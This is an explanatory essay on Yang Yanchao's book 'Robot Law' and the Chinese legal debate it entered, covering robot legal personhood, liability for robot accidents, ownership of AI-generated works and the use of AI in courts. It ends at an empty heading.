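# Yang Yanchao's 2019 book "Robot Law" (《机器人法：构建人类未来新秩序》): its claims and its reception

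## The author, the book and the debate it entered

*Robot Law: Building a New Order for Humanity's Future* (《机器人法：构建人类未来新秩序》), by the Chinese legal scholar Yang Yanchao, is about how law should govern relations between humans and robots. Law Press China published the book, which has at least 446 pages, in 2019. At the time, Chinese lawyers were debating whether robots could hold rights, who should pay when a robot injures someone, and who owns a poem or an invention made by a machine.

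Yang is a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, directs its centre on science, technology and law, and is a professor at the academy's university, according to Yang's 2022 paper for a Japanese-Chinese symposium, *人工知能と知的財産権の変革* ("Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Intellectual Property"). An earlier book, 《作品精神权利论》 ("On Moral Rights in Works", Law Press, 2007), dealt with an author's personal rights in a work, such as being named and keeping the work unaltered, as distinct from the right to earn from it. Machine-written works cause problems here sooner than in most of copyright law, because a right to be named requires somebody to name. In the 2022 paper, Yang draws on the 2007 book for the presumption that whoever signs a work is its author, and extends it to works signed by an AI.

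Yang also helps build robots, in the form of programs that read and write legal documents. *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析* (2020) ("A Jurisprudential Analysis of the Application of AI in Adjudication") describes Yang's account of experiments at a laboratory that had by then worked on legal AI for more than ten years.

### What the book covers

Six notes in the 2020 paper cite *Robot Law* by page, and they show where in the book several of its subjects appear. The notes do not show how Yang divided the book into parts, which readers it was for, or what argument is behind the phrase "new order".

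Pages 77 to 84 concern legal data and machine learning. In Yang's 2020 account, a program processes a large stock of past judgments, statutes and scholarly writing, and gradually forms a way of reasoning that resembles a person's. In the same pages, the paper distinguishes "linear" from "non-linear" logic, using a disputed contract as an example. Whether the signature is genuine is a linear question because it has a yes-or-no answer, and a program that has studied the signatory's earlier handwriting can answer it fairly accurately. If the signature is genuine but the signatory claims to have signed under threat and offers a recording as proof, someone must judge the circumstances of the recording and how it relates to the contract. This is a non-linear question, and Yang thought the programs of 2020 handled such questions badly.

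Yang uses these words loosely. Neural networks are non-linear in the mathematical sense, so Yang must mean something nearer to "self-contained" and "dependent on context". Yang bases a proposal in the 2020 paper on this distinction. Human judges would mainly find the facts and machines would mainly apply the law to them, with the division shifting as algorithms improve. A practising lawyer might well object that choosing and reading the right rule can take as much judgement of context as weighing a recording does. Yang grants part of this, acknowledging that a program trained on old cases has no basis for deciding a new kind of case, and that its reasoning goes out of date when the legislature changes the statute.

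On pages 122 and 123, Yang describes a robot called FILE. After many experiments, according to Yang, it could draft the professional opinions that lawyers submit for their clients in intellectual property cases. By 2020 the laboratory had moved on to drafting judgments, with mixed results. Homicide cases went poorly because their backgrounds, relationships and motives differ so much. Traffic offences and intellectual property disputes, which repeat the same patterns, went better. Yang gives no error rates for either group, so it is hard to know how good the better results were.

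On page 446 Yang criticises what the book calls the algorithm "black hole" (English writers usually say "black box"). Nobody outside the manufacturer can see how a robot reaches its decision, Yang argues, because manufacturers treat their algorithms as trade secrets. Publishing the algorithms would not be enough, because most people cannot follow the mathematics or the code, and so a party to a lawsuit has no way to argue against the machine. In 2020 Yang proposed that courts be required to publish the formulas, code and design ideas behind any algorithm they use, online and from the first day of use, and that a specialised body examine algorithms challenged by litigants or members of the public. The proposal assumes that ordinary litigants would still need to hire experts to read what the courts published.

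All of this is about robots that do legal work, which most people would not expect from the title. But the sample is skewed, because the 2020 paper is about courts and naturally cites the pages relevant to them.

Yang uses "robot" in the loose, popular sense, so "robot law" covers AI generally, including systems such as FILE that have no body. Guo Shaofei (2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the 'Electronic Person' as a Legal Subject"), objected to this usage when looking for a name for AI in law, because China's national standard defines a robot as a programmable mechanism that moves about in its environment to carry out tasks. Many such machines have little or no intelligence, Guo argued, and much AI has no body.

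The subtitle, "Building a New Order for Humanity's Future", leaves open whether robots would be members of that order, with rights and duties, or would remain things it regulates. Most of the Chinese debate around the book was about this question.

### The terms of the debate

A legal subject is anyone or anything that the law allows to hold rights and owe duties in its own name. A woman who buys a flat is a legal subject because she can own it, sue over it and owe tax on it. The flat is only an object of her rights.

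The law can also treat an organisation, such as a company, as a legal subject, and the organisation is then called a legal person. When a company borrows from a bank, the company owes the money, and the bank cannot ordinarily collect it from the shareholders. Nobody supposes that the company has thoughts apart from those of the people who run it.

This is why some scholars find the company a promising model for AI. They use the term "fictional subject" for something the law treats as a legal subject for a practical purpose, without claiming that it has a mind. An example would be an AI registered as the owner of a song, with a human agent to license the song and collect the fees. In 2022, Yang favoured exploring this status, with the legal person as the precedent. The closely related "electronic person" is a proposed legal status for autonomous robots, which its supporters think need not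 be a fiction. Guo, one of those supporters, argues that AI already has the features on which the law bases the standing of existing legal subjects.

The opposing view is the tool theory, which holds that AI is an instrument, so its acts and products belong to the people behind it. On this theory, a picture generated by a program is no different in principle from a photograph, which belongs to the photographer and not to the camera. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An Analysis of the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), accepted the tool theory for early AI but expected a fictional status to become a possible answer as machines grew more autonomous. By 2020 Yang was writing that robots in the courtroom had already gone far beyond the tool theory.

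How far beyond depends on whether the AI is weak or strong. Weak AI is built for particular tasks. The standard example is AlphaGo, the program that defeated a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Strong AI has general, human-like reasoning and judgement, so the same machine could diagnose an illness, plead a case in court and decide whether a promise was worth keeping. The philosopher John Searle introduced the distinction in 1980, using "weak AI" for computers that help in the study of the mind and "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer is equivalent to a mind. Lawyers in this debate mostly use the terms for levels of ability instead.

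The difference between weak and strong AI matters when reading work from these years. Shi Guanbin (2018), in *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On Copyright Protection for the Creations of Intelligent Robots"), observed that the whole legal discussion assumed weak AI. Shi compared the arrival of strong AI to that of extraterrestrials, and argued that existing law could not handle relations between two advanced species. Yang likewise limited the 2022 predictions to the era of weak AI, but urged legal theorists to prepare for what would follow. Guo drew the line less sharply, arguing that even weak AI has some power to judge and act for itself within its programming, and that this is enough to raise the question of its status.

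### Why the question was live in China

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its development plan for a new generation of AI, which made AI a national strategy. As Guo quotes it, the State Council called for work to "clarify" AI's "legal subject", together with the related rights, duties and responsibilities. The Chinese phrase could refer to what kind of legal subject an AI should be, or only to which person or company is the legal subject when an AI is involved. Guo cites the clause in introducing the case for electronic persons, but it is not enough to establish that case on its own, because the second reading is compatible with the tool theory.

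The term "electronic person" had come from Europe. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee published a draft report on civil law rules for robots on 31 May 2016 and adopted it on 12 January 2017, and the full Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February. In paragraph 59, which Chinese scholars seized on, the Parliament asked for a study of possible legal measures, including a special status in the long run for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Robots with that status would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The status might also apply where robots made decisions on their own or dealt independently with other people. The resolution did not itself give any robot legal personhood.

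On 25 October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot with a woman's face. According to Guo, Sophia could recognise faces and imitate 62 facial expressions but could not move about freely. It is difficult to see what citizenship could have meant for such a machine, but the announcement worked very well as publicity. Less than a month later, Wang Shujun (2017), who teaches law, discussed Sophia alongside the European proposal and the State Council's plan in *AI development carries inherent legal risks*, an opinion piece for the state newspaper China Daily. Wang asked whether the law should treat a robot as a "machine" or a "human being", and whether the machine itself or its designer, developer, owner or user should be held responsible if a driverless car or a nursing robot hurts someone. Wang also asked who would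 hold the copyright if a robot composed good music, and for how long.

Guo adds two older precedents, both weaker than they appear. In November 2010 Paro, a furry Japanese robot seal that keeps old people company, was entered in a household register with its inventor listed as the father. In February 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that federal law allowed the regulator to treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" of a car. Its letter addressed how vehicle safety standards apply to self-driving cars and did not make the software liable for anything. Guo concedes that such cases are few and that some are only proposals, but still counts them as practical support for electronic persons.

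Yang explains Chinese courts' turn to AI software by a rise in cases and a fall in the number of judges. A 2015 reform required courts to register every case that met the legal conditions, and in the first month they took in about 1.13 million, 29% more than a year earlier. A second reform restricted who could sit as a judge, and the number of judges fell from over 210,000 to about 120,000 by 2017. The high court in Beijing introduced a system called "Rui Faguan" (roughly, "wise judge"), and the Shanghai courts developed one known as "206" for criminal cases. Chinese legal writers had used the terms "robot judge" and "robot lawyer" since at least 2000, when, as Yang notes, the technology was nowhere near good enough, but courts were using early versions of it by the time *Robot Law* appeared.

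Many legal scholars responded. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in Legal Research on AI"), reports that work on AI in criminal law grew explosively from 2017, and suggests the State Council's plan as a possible cause. Liu argues that much of this work joined "AI" to "law" more or less at random, invented false problems and produced an academic bubble. *Robot Law* came out in the same year as Liu's article, in the middle of this boom.

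The charge has some force against speculation about machines that did not exist, but less against the questions that legislators then had to settle. China was drafting its Civil Code, the general statute on private law. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战* ("New Challenges to Civil Law Scholarship in the Age of AI"), wanted the drafters to respond to AI in the rules on personality rights, data, intellectual property and liability for harm, while leaving room for the technology to develop. Others left the question of status aside. Zhang Shouwen (2019), in *人工智能产业发展的经济法规制* ("Regulating the Development of the AI Industry through Economic Law"), treated AI as an industry for the state to encourage or restrain through taxation, finance, competition law and consumer protection. Yet the editors of the journal issue in which Zhang's article appeared introduced it with the worry that people might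 mistreat highly intelligent robots.

Sun put legal personality first among these questions. Guo did the same, reasoning that the answers on copyright, liability and contract all depend on whether an AI is a legal subject or object. Shi disagreed, at least about copyright, arguing that the law could protect what a robot creates without first deciding the robot's legal status.

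## Whether robots can be legal persons, and who answers for the harm they do

According to Shi Guanbin's *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of AI", 2019), Yang proposed a "virtual personality" (虚拟人格) for intelligent robots in a 2018 article on AI and intellectual property. In 2022 Yang favoured exploring a fictional status for AI. It would be odd if *Robot Law*, published between the two in 2019, had rejected the idea.

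That is still an inference. Yang's 2020 paper never cites the book on whether a robot can be a person, and "virtual personality" could mean anything from an entry in a register to the right to own a house. Yang favoured some artificial legal status for robots in the years around the book's publication, but how far *Robot Law* itself went is unconfirmed.

### The case for a fictional subject

Yang's reasoning is clearest in the 2022 paper. It is about authorship rather than accidents, but it contains a general argument about when the law should create a new legal subject.

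Yang begins by claiming that AI is not a tool in the traditional sense, because it learns and decides for itself. The developer of a writing program, for example, knows its algorithm exactly but cannot fully control what it writes, because the output also depends on a mass of data and on training. Yang concludes that the law cannot simply credit the developer with whatever the program produces.

Yang then rules out the human candidates. Crediting the developer would confuse skill at programming with skill at writing. Crediting the owners of the training material would ignore the developer's part, and there may be too many owners to count.

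Yang then turns to the company, which legislators made a legal subject even though it has no body or mind. In Yang's view, the main use of this legal fiction is to settle who gets what, and treating an AI as a legal subject could do the same. Outsiders would know whom to deal with, and the developer, the investors and the AI's human agent would have a framework for dividing their shares. Yang concludes only that the idea deserves further study.

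This argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious, so Yang can't be refuted by pointing out that the machine feels nothing. But the first step is too weak to support Yang's conclusion. A dog also learns and makes decisions that its owner cannot fully control, yet the law treats it as property and holds the owner liable if it bites someone. Lack of control may justify a special rule about credit or blame, but it is not enough on its own to justify giving the AI rights.

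The list of candidates is also too short because it leaves out the machine's user and the firm that runs it. This matters even more for injuries than for poems, since users and operators are among the first an injured person would think of suing.

Yang takes the fictional status from the European Parliament's draft report on robots, where its purpose was to compensate for damage, and applies it to authorship. Applying his version to liability is not straightforward, because an AI that owns nothing can still be entitled to future royalties but needs money to pay compensation when an accident happens.

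Yang's 2020 paper states that robots have outgrown the tool theory and cites in support an article by the legal scholar Xu Zhongyuan on the "instrumental personality" of robots. As Shi describes this position, the law would make robots legal subjects so that they could serve people better, much as the German Civil Code gave organisations legal capacity without implying that they had moral standing. If that is right, something can be both a tool and a legal subject, and showing that AI is more than a tool is neither necessary nor sufficient for Yang's conclusion.

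The electronic person rests on a bolder claim, that AI already has the qualities that make existing legal subjects eligible for that status. Guo defines it as a machine or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. This excludes cash machines and automated share-trading systems, which complete transactions without human checks but only follow steps people set in advance. Sun also sets a factual test, under which legal personality requires "autonomous consciousness" and the ability to express intentions. Both positions therefore depend on what machines are actually like, while Yang's depends mostly on whether the fiction would be useful.

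### Why a robot might not be like a company

The most thorough reply in Chinese is Feng Jie's *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of AI Entities"), published in the fourth issue of the journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学) in 2019, the same year as the book. The paper draws on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a "person" in law is a convenient name for a bundle of rights and duties.

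Feng sets two conditions for being a legal subject. The law must grant the entity standing to hold rights and owe duties, and the entity must have a capacity of will. It must be aware of its rights and choose whether to use them, and be aware of its duties and adjust its conduct to the consequences of breaking them. Having a will is not enough, since slaves had one and the law of slave-owning societies still denied them standing.

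Companies pass the test because people supply their will. When a director signs a lease as the company's charter provides, the law attributes the signature to the company. The company's property belongs collectively to its members, and the company pays damages from it. Legislators grant the company separate standing because this benefits people, by limiting shareholders' liability and preventing their personal creditors from seizing the company's assets.

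Feng argues that robots are different, because they do not consist of people and no human will is at work when they act. Feng accepts almost all of Yang's first step, that advanced robots can know things about themselves, pursue goals and correct their own behaviour, but replies that chimpanzees can do this too. A chimpanzee that is hit for taking another's banana will stop taking bananas because it has learned that theft leads to blows, not that theft is wrong. In Feng's view, a robot also responds only to outcomes, and "right" and "duty" are just ones and zeros in its program.

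Feng writes about "strong AI" and Yang about "weak AI", but the machines they discuss overlap heavily because they define the terms differently. Feng uses "strong" for systems that learn rules from examples and "weak" for those whose rules a programmer wrote in advance, while Yang counts present-day learning systems as weak. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about legal personhood, not technology. Feng denies that the legal personhood of companies is a precedent for robots, and Yang's argument implies, contrary to Feng's view, that a legal subject needs no will of its own.

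Feng's argument is open to challenge on this last point. A newborn baby can inherit a house without understanding rights or duties, and Shi makes much the same point about people without legal capacity, in reply to others who tie personhood to qualities of mind. Feng notes that the law attributes a guardian's acts to a ward who cannot act, but it could likewise attribute a human agent's acts to a robot, and Yang's scheme includes such an agent. Feng's description of the machines is also dated. It fits sentencing software that matches the facts of a case to past outcomes, but the language models of 2026 can explain what a rule is for and apply it to new facts. It seems unwise to make accident law depend on the philosophical dispute over whether this amounts to understanding a norm.

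Feng also argues that the law exists for human benefit, so robot personhood would have to do people some good, whether or not robots have minds. Feng finds no such benefit. Making a robot apologise or sending it to prison would be pointless. A robot also starts with no money, so somebody else has to provide the compensation. Feng considers three ways to do this. The owner, producer or user can pay directly, they can set up a compensation fund, or the law can require the producer or owner to buy insurance, as it does for cars. All three work while the robot remains a thing in law, since even the

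compensation fund would make only the fund itself a new legal person.

Feng also gives an example of how personhood could do harm. A pet owner sets aside a small sum as the pet's "independent property" and tells anyone the animal bites that they can claim only from that sum. The owner thereby avoids paying part of the damages. Anyone who proposes robot personhood as a way of paying for injuries has to explain why it would not work like this.

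### Shi's compromise

Shi agrees with Yang that the law could make robots legal subjects, and Shi's view on whether it should do so now is close to Feng's. Shi answers the worry that this would degrade human beings by arguing that companies have always been instruments for making their investors money, yet their legal personality has not lowered anyone's status.

Shi had already outlined how it might work in the 2018 article on robot creations. Each robot would leave the factory with compulsory insurance, and the sum insured would serve as its starting assets, on the model of a company's registered capital. The robot would still have an owner, who would hold its earnings and could dispose of them. If the robot injured someone, the insurance would pay first, and the earnings held by the owner could then be used too.

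After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again. If insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil dealings, and an owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything that followed. The rule is sensible because it would in effect let insurers take dangerous robots out of circulation. The earnings are a weaker part of the plan, because an owner who is free to spend them may well have done so before the accident, and Shi's outline does not require a reserve.

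Shi designs all this but concludes that there is no urgent need for it. Copyright law can work without robot personhood, and product liability or special insurance can deal with driverless cars. Shi adds that no scholar seemed to have proposed personhood as the answer to driverless-car accidents.

John Frank Weaver, an American lawyer, made a more general proposal in *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The Legal Liability of AI Robots", 2019), a Chinese translation from his book. He wanted AI itself to be liable for some of its wrongs, with compensation paid from insurance or a reserve fund. This would apply only if the human supervisor was not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the AI had caused the harm, and the product had no defect. This is probably the best case for robot personhood in this area, because it covers only accidents that might leave nobody liable under ordinary rules. But the owner could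 insure against such accidents instead, and the victim would receive the same money.

### Who would pay

Suppose a driverless car injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to one million yuan.

Under product liability, the manufacturer pays the million out of its revenue or its own insurance if a defect in the car caused the injury. Proving the defect is difficult. Shi reports one proposal for cars that drive themselves but can signal the driver to take over. The driver would pay if the car signalled and the driver did nothing, and the manufacturer would pay if the car never signalled. Other scholars objected that heavy liability would discourage manufacturers, or that victims might receive nothing. In 2020, Yang expected much product liability to become "algorithm liability" as products and algorithms merged. The specialist body that Yang wanted for examining algorithms might help the pedestrian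 prove a defect, although Yang worked out its procedures only for algorithms used in courts.

If the law instead makes the owner liable for the car as for a dog, whether or not the car was defective, the owner pays the million from savings or insurance. The pedestrian no longer has to prove a defect, but the owner may be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance reduces that risk.

If the car were a legal person under Shi's plan, with 600,000 yuan of insurance and 100,000 yuan in earned fares that the owner still held, the pedestrian would get 700,000 yuan. If the car had a defect, the manufacturer could be made to cover the other 300,000, because Shi keeps product liability alongside the scheme. If there was no defect and the insurance was in order, the pedestrian would bear that loss. All of the 700,000 would still come from people or companies, as premiums or as fares that the owner would otherwise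 have kept.

In this example, then, personhood mainly caps what the owner has to pay. That might be good policy. Limited liability is a large part of why companies exist, and one argument for electronic persons is that limiting the liability of the people behind them would encourage AI development. But legislators could set the same cap by statute without making the car a person, and everyone could then see that they were asking pedestrians to subsidise the industry.

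The care robot is a harder case for the tool theory because the robot hasn't malfunctioned. It detects that supplies are low and orders good ones for 800 yuan, but the patient thinks 500 would have been enough. If the robot is merely the patient's tool, the order counts as the patient's own and the patient pays the 800. Product liability is little help unless the patient can show that the ordering software was defective. Owner's liability helps only if someone else owns the robot, such as a nursing home, which would then pay the extra 300.

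Supporters of electronic personhood would treat the robot as the patient's agent and apply the law of agency, expecting this to make patients trust such robots more. But an agent's purchases bind the person it acts for, so if the robot bought expensive towels within its authority, the patient would still have to pay. The patient could hope to refuse only if the robot had exceeded its authority. The shop would then have to seek payment from the robot, whose only asset might be an insurance policy that covers injuries to people but not unpaid purchases.

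A limit on the robot's authority, say 500 yuan an order, would help the patient more than legal status would, and a robot can have such a limit without that status. In September 2026 Li Shuguang, the dean of law at Tianjin University, called for rules on the identity, authorisation, record-keeping and control of AI agents (Chen Bin, 2026, *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*, "Experts Discuss How to Solve the Legal Problems of the AI Era").

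Real accidents have since provided some evidence. In March 2026, four humanoid robots were performing in a shopping centre in Linyi, Shandong province, when a boy climbed over the safety line. One robot, in the middle of a martial arts routine, could not stop in time and hit him with its leg. The rental company paid all his medical and nutrition costs, according to Zhao Li and Pan Xinyi (2026), in *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* ("Robot Rental Disputes Are Frequent: How Is Liability Decided?").

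The law professor Zhang Li told the two reporters that if the rental company also sends an operator who makes a mistake, the company is liable under Article 1191 of the Civil Code, which makes employers answer for harm their staff do at work. According to Zhang, the event organiser is mainly responsible if the cause is a slippery floor or a missing barrier, and the manufacturer if it is a defect or an inadequate warning.

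Fault is harder to assign when an accident has mixed causes. At a restaurant opening in Hangzhou in December 2025, a robot lost its balance on a red carpet and smashed a drinks machine. The organiser blamed the rental company's handling, the company said it had asked for level ground, and their contract did not cover the point. Each side bore its own losses. Making the robot a legal person would have added another party to the dispute without settling who was at fault.

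Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, likewise favour product liability, finding that intelligent robots fit neither of the existing kinds of person in civil law. (This is L. Yang, not Yang Yanchao.)

### Ethical rules and the limits of robots' rights

The complaint about the algorithm "black hole" is the closest thing to an ethical rule among the passages in *Robot Law* that Yang later cites. Yang does not cite the book for a code of conduct for robots, a rule on compensation or a list of rights that robots should not have.

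In the 2020 paper Yang turned the complaint into three principles for algorithms used in courts. Their data and results must be truthful, they must not discriminate by age, sex, ethnicity, education or household registration, and they must comply with the law. If an algorithm violated these principles, the courts might have to correct it or stop using it. A litigant could also ask the reviewing body to find that the fault had affected a judgment, and that finding would support a request to set the judgment aside. In practice these duties would fall on the courts and the companies that supply them rather than on the robots.

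Yang also limited robots' authority that year, writing that judging is part of how human society governs itself and that people will accept only other people as judges. A robot may advise the judge, but mediation and other work that calls for feeling stays with humans. In 2022 Yang limited robots' rights as well, writing that an AI might hold property rights in its works, but that its right to keep a work unaltered would not protect any personal interest of the robot's. This limited personhood is much further from human rights than the phrase "virtual personality" suggests.

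The scholar Yang Qingfeng went further in comments to the magazine 新民周刊 (2025) ("Xinmin Weekly"), rejecting a "complete tool theory" of humanoid robots and saying people should see them as "potential others". Yang Qingfeng suggested that basic principles could set the scope of the robots' rights while leaving the robots some freedom to learn without supervision.

The Chinese government has since moved in the opposite direction. On 30 November 2026 the science ministry released ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots, which Wen Jinghua (2026) summarised in *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* ("China Issues Ethical Guidelines for Developing Intelligent Robots"). Robots should be clearly marked as robots and must not pass for human, and people must be able to supervise them, intervene and shut them down. Developers of companion robots may not make stronger emotional attachment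 a design goal. Li Tao of Nankai University told Liu Yin (2026), in *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* ("Releasing Robots' Potential for Innovation, Holding the Line on Human Safety"), that humans bear the final responsibility under the guidelines. This is close to Feng's conclusion, but it does not quite exclude Yang's fictional subject, since a company is a legal person even though people control it and can wind it up.

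## Who owns what robots create, and what happens to data

The passages of *Robot Law* that Yang later cites treat data as material for machines to learn from. Yang's 2020 paper cites page 84 for the remark that judgments, statutes and legal scholarship are valuable "food" for robots. Chinese copyright law protects legal scholarship but not judgments or statutes. The only material on intellectual property that Yang cites from the book concerns FILE, the program that drafted lawyers' opinions in intellectual property cases.

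On the question of who owns a machine's output, Yang's later papers do not cite the book. Yang's theory of ownership is in a 2022 paper in Waseda University's *Comparative Law Review*, which also takes the point about data further. Yang writes that old works nobody uses any more regain value as training material, and that the results mix so many people's work that any one person's part is hard to pick out.

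### Works made by AI alone

For works that an AI makes without human direction, Yang considers three possible owners: the AI's developer, the owners of the training material, and the AI itself as a fictional subject.

When a program writes a poem after learning from a million others, Yang objects to calling its developer the author because a good programmer would then pass for a good poet. This objection is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument against letting the developer earn money from the poem, because the law can separate authorship from the right to profit. In China, for example, an engineer who draws plans at work can keep the right to be named while the employer holds the other rights.

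Yang rules out the owners of the million poems mainly because there would be too many to trace. But Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* ("A Study of Copyright and Ownership in AI Output in China"), favours the holders of the data, alone or jointly with others involved. A data holder may be a single firm with a large collection, which would be easier to trace, but the poets would then be left out.

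The remaining candidate for owner is the AI itself. Yang claims that making it the owner would simplify licensing for outsiders, settle the relationships among the developer, the investors and the AI's human agent, and stop the public from confusing the AI's achievements with the developer's.

The first two are real needs, but human or corporate ownership would meet them just as well. Shi's 2018 article offers one way to do this, by treating the robot's work as the indirect creation of its owner. A label naming the program that wrote the poem would be enough to resolve the confusion over credit. Under Yang's scheme, if the poem earns 10,000 yuan, the money goes to the AI in name, but somebody still has to decide how the developer and the investors split it, which is the hardest part.

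Yang does not consider leaving the poem without an owner. Yu Wenwen (2022), in *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属* ("Ownership of AI-Generated Content in Copyright Law Revisited"), would put such works in the public domain, where anyone may use them, because copyright exists to encourage human creators. Owning a poem does not motivate a program to write more. Its developer might invest more if the poems earned money, but Ding Wenjie (2023), in *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* ("Copyright Law's Return to Its Own Logic in View of General AI"), argues that the law need not add a reward where existing laws or the market already sustain production of the works. For works made without human direction, the public domain seems a better starting point than inventing an owner.

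### Algorithm deduction

Most creative work with AI involves a person too. Yang's example is the smartphone camera, which focuses, adjusts colours and smooths faces by itself. People who cannot draw can now get good pictures by describing them, so manual skill matters less and imagination matters more. Yang argues that current law has no way to assess imagination and proposes "algorithm deduction", in which an examiner would subtract the algorithm's contribution from the finished result and treat the remainder as the human contribution. A larger remainder would make legal protection more likely.

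Yang states this principle but gives no procedure for applying it. With invented numbers, it might work like this for a picture. A woman asks a program for a fox serving tea in a railway carriage, then revises her instructions thirty times, making the fox old, moving the lamp and putting snow outside the window. An examiner lists 40 features of the final picture and runs her original request through the program several more times. On average, 28 of the 40 features appear without her revisions, so her contribution is the remaining 12, or 30%.

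But the fox and the carriage were also her ideas. If the examiner subtracts only what the program draws when somebody asks for "a picture", that removes perhaps 4 features, and her share rises to 90%. The lower figure is probably right for copyright, which protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. The higher figure looks fairer for a patent, where the value may lie in the technical idea.

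The choice of unit matters even more. If she spent two hours and the computer spent a minute, she contributed about 99% of the time but none of the pixels.

Yang hints at a different unit, the distance between an invention and what already existed. Yang writes that AI can calculate this distance and that the distance reflects the contribution of human imagination. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which begins with a machine that supposedly invented two things by itself. If machines can invent new things on their own, the distance can't measure how much a human contributed.

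Another candidate is the work of revising instructions, where *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准* (2024) ("On the Standard for Copyright in AI-Generated Content") locates the human effort. Thirty revisions show effort, but Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026), in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("How Copyright Law Can Fulfil Its Function in the Age of AI"), point out that elaborate instructions do not necessarily have a stable connection with the result. If the woman runs her final instructions fifty times and gets fifty very different foxes, she chose one of them but did not determine what it looked like.

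That suggests the most defensible unit is the number of features that her instructions reliably produce and that the program would not have produced without them. Even then, the examiner must decide whether "warm evening light" is one feature or five, and must still have access to the same version of the program. The manufacturer's secrecy, which *Robot Law* criticizes on page 446, would make counting even harder.

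A percentage may be unnecessary, because a judge can apply either of two other tests without one. *机器中的作者与创作* (2024) ("Author and Creation in the Machine") also begins by setting aside the machine's part, but its test is whether the person had a detailed enough plan and controlled how the machine carried it out. Ding Wenjie's test is whether the human or the AI made the main contribution to the original expression. Yang never says how large the remainder must be, so the woman's 30% might earn her full copyright or none. The proposal doesn't imply that she would own 30% of the picture.

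### Four predicted changes

Yang predicts that intellectual property will come to resemble ownership of physical things in four ways.

One prediction is that copyright will become purely a property right. Authors now also have personal rights, such as the right to be named, which Yang examined in the 2007 book. Yang argues that an AI's signature only marks where a work came from, much as possession marks who has a bicycle. The right to keep the work unaltered would become an owner's right to decide what happens to a thing. This is sensible enough for machines, but it would be a real loss for people, because an owner can sell a bicycle along with all control over it, while a novelist who sells the publishing rights can still object to a mutilated edition. Yang argues that works made with AI blend too many contributions to express anyone's personality, but many novels still have one author.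 The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Yang's case against the developer, which depends on the public learning from the name on a work whom to admire.

Yang also expects rights that are now open to challenge to become settled. A patent office may have to cancel a patent because somebody finds an earlier machine of the same design. Yang blames scattered information and weak tools, and describes the trademark opposition procedure as a way of using the public to catch what examiners miss. An AI that could search everything would let fewer bad patents through. But rights can also be cancelled because of what happens after they are granted. China can cancel a trademark that its owner has not used for three years, and no human or AI examiner can know at registration whether that will happen.

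The change with the widest effects is the shift from legal to technical protection. Suing is expensive, so many owners give up. Yang expects software to provide much of the protection by checking whether a work is original, blocking copies before publication, admitting only paying users and collecting evidence. According to Yang, WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing service, already screens articles on its public accounts in this way. For evidence, a photographer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and store it on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to rewrite. This proves that the file existed by a certain date, but not that the photographer took the picture, since a thief can compute a hash too.

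Fair use allows people to use protected works in certain ways without permission or payment. Yang concedes that this will be harder for ordinary people once owners can control every copy, but argues in the paper that the public will be protected because the main concern of intellectual property law will shift from balancing interests to preventing monopoly.

This answer is too thin. Suppose a teacher wants to show a class two pages of a textbook, and the publisher's software blocks it. Competition law mostly deals with agreements between firms, mergers and the abuse of a dominant position. A small publisher has no such position, so the teacher has no claim, and even a case against a dominant publisher would end long after the lesson. Jiao Heping (2023), in *算法私人执法对版权公共领域的侵蚀及其应对* ("How Private Enforcement by Algorithm Erodes Copyright's Public Domain, and How to Respond"), finds that automated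 enforcement already restricts personal use, quotation and research. Jiao's remedies are more practical: build these exceptions into the software, have people review special cases, impose punitive damages for malicious complaints, and improve users' appeals, which the teacher could use.

Yang's language later softened. In *Sora影视创作模式引发的版权变革与应对* ("Copyright Change Brought by Sora's Mode of Film-making, and Responses to It", 2024), about OpenAI's video generator, Yang again wrote of finding a balance, this time between individual rights and technical progress, and listed fair use among the matters the law must reconsider.

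The last prediction concerns damages for copyright infringement. The value of a copied song is hard to determine, so Chinese law lets judges choose a figure up to a legal maximum, which the amended Copyright Law raised to five million yuan. Yang wants a model to calculate the figure from data about the infringement, such as how often it happened and sales before and after it, and from the awards in the most similar past cases. The judge could change the result but would have to explain why, with fuller reasons for a large change.

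The 2020 paper gives some support to this, since intellectual property disputes were among the repetitive cases in which Yang's laboratory had its better results. But it also warns that a program's reasoning goes out of date when the law changes. For example, the maximum for damages was 500,000 yuan before the amendment, so a model trained on older awards would tend to set damages too low.

In 2020 Yang also observed that judges with little experience of a kind of case are more likely to follow a robot's advice. Requiring judges to give reasons only when they disagree would strengthen that tendency. If the model suggests 80,000 yuan, a busy judge can accept it without comment, but must write a careful explanation to award 300,000. The award of 80,000 then becomes another past case for the model to learn from. A better rule would make judges explain agreement too, and would apply Yang's 2020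 proposals for publishing and reviewing court algorithms to the damages model.

### What courts have decided

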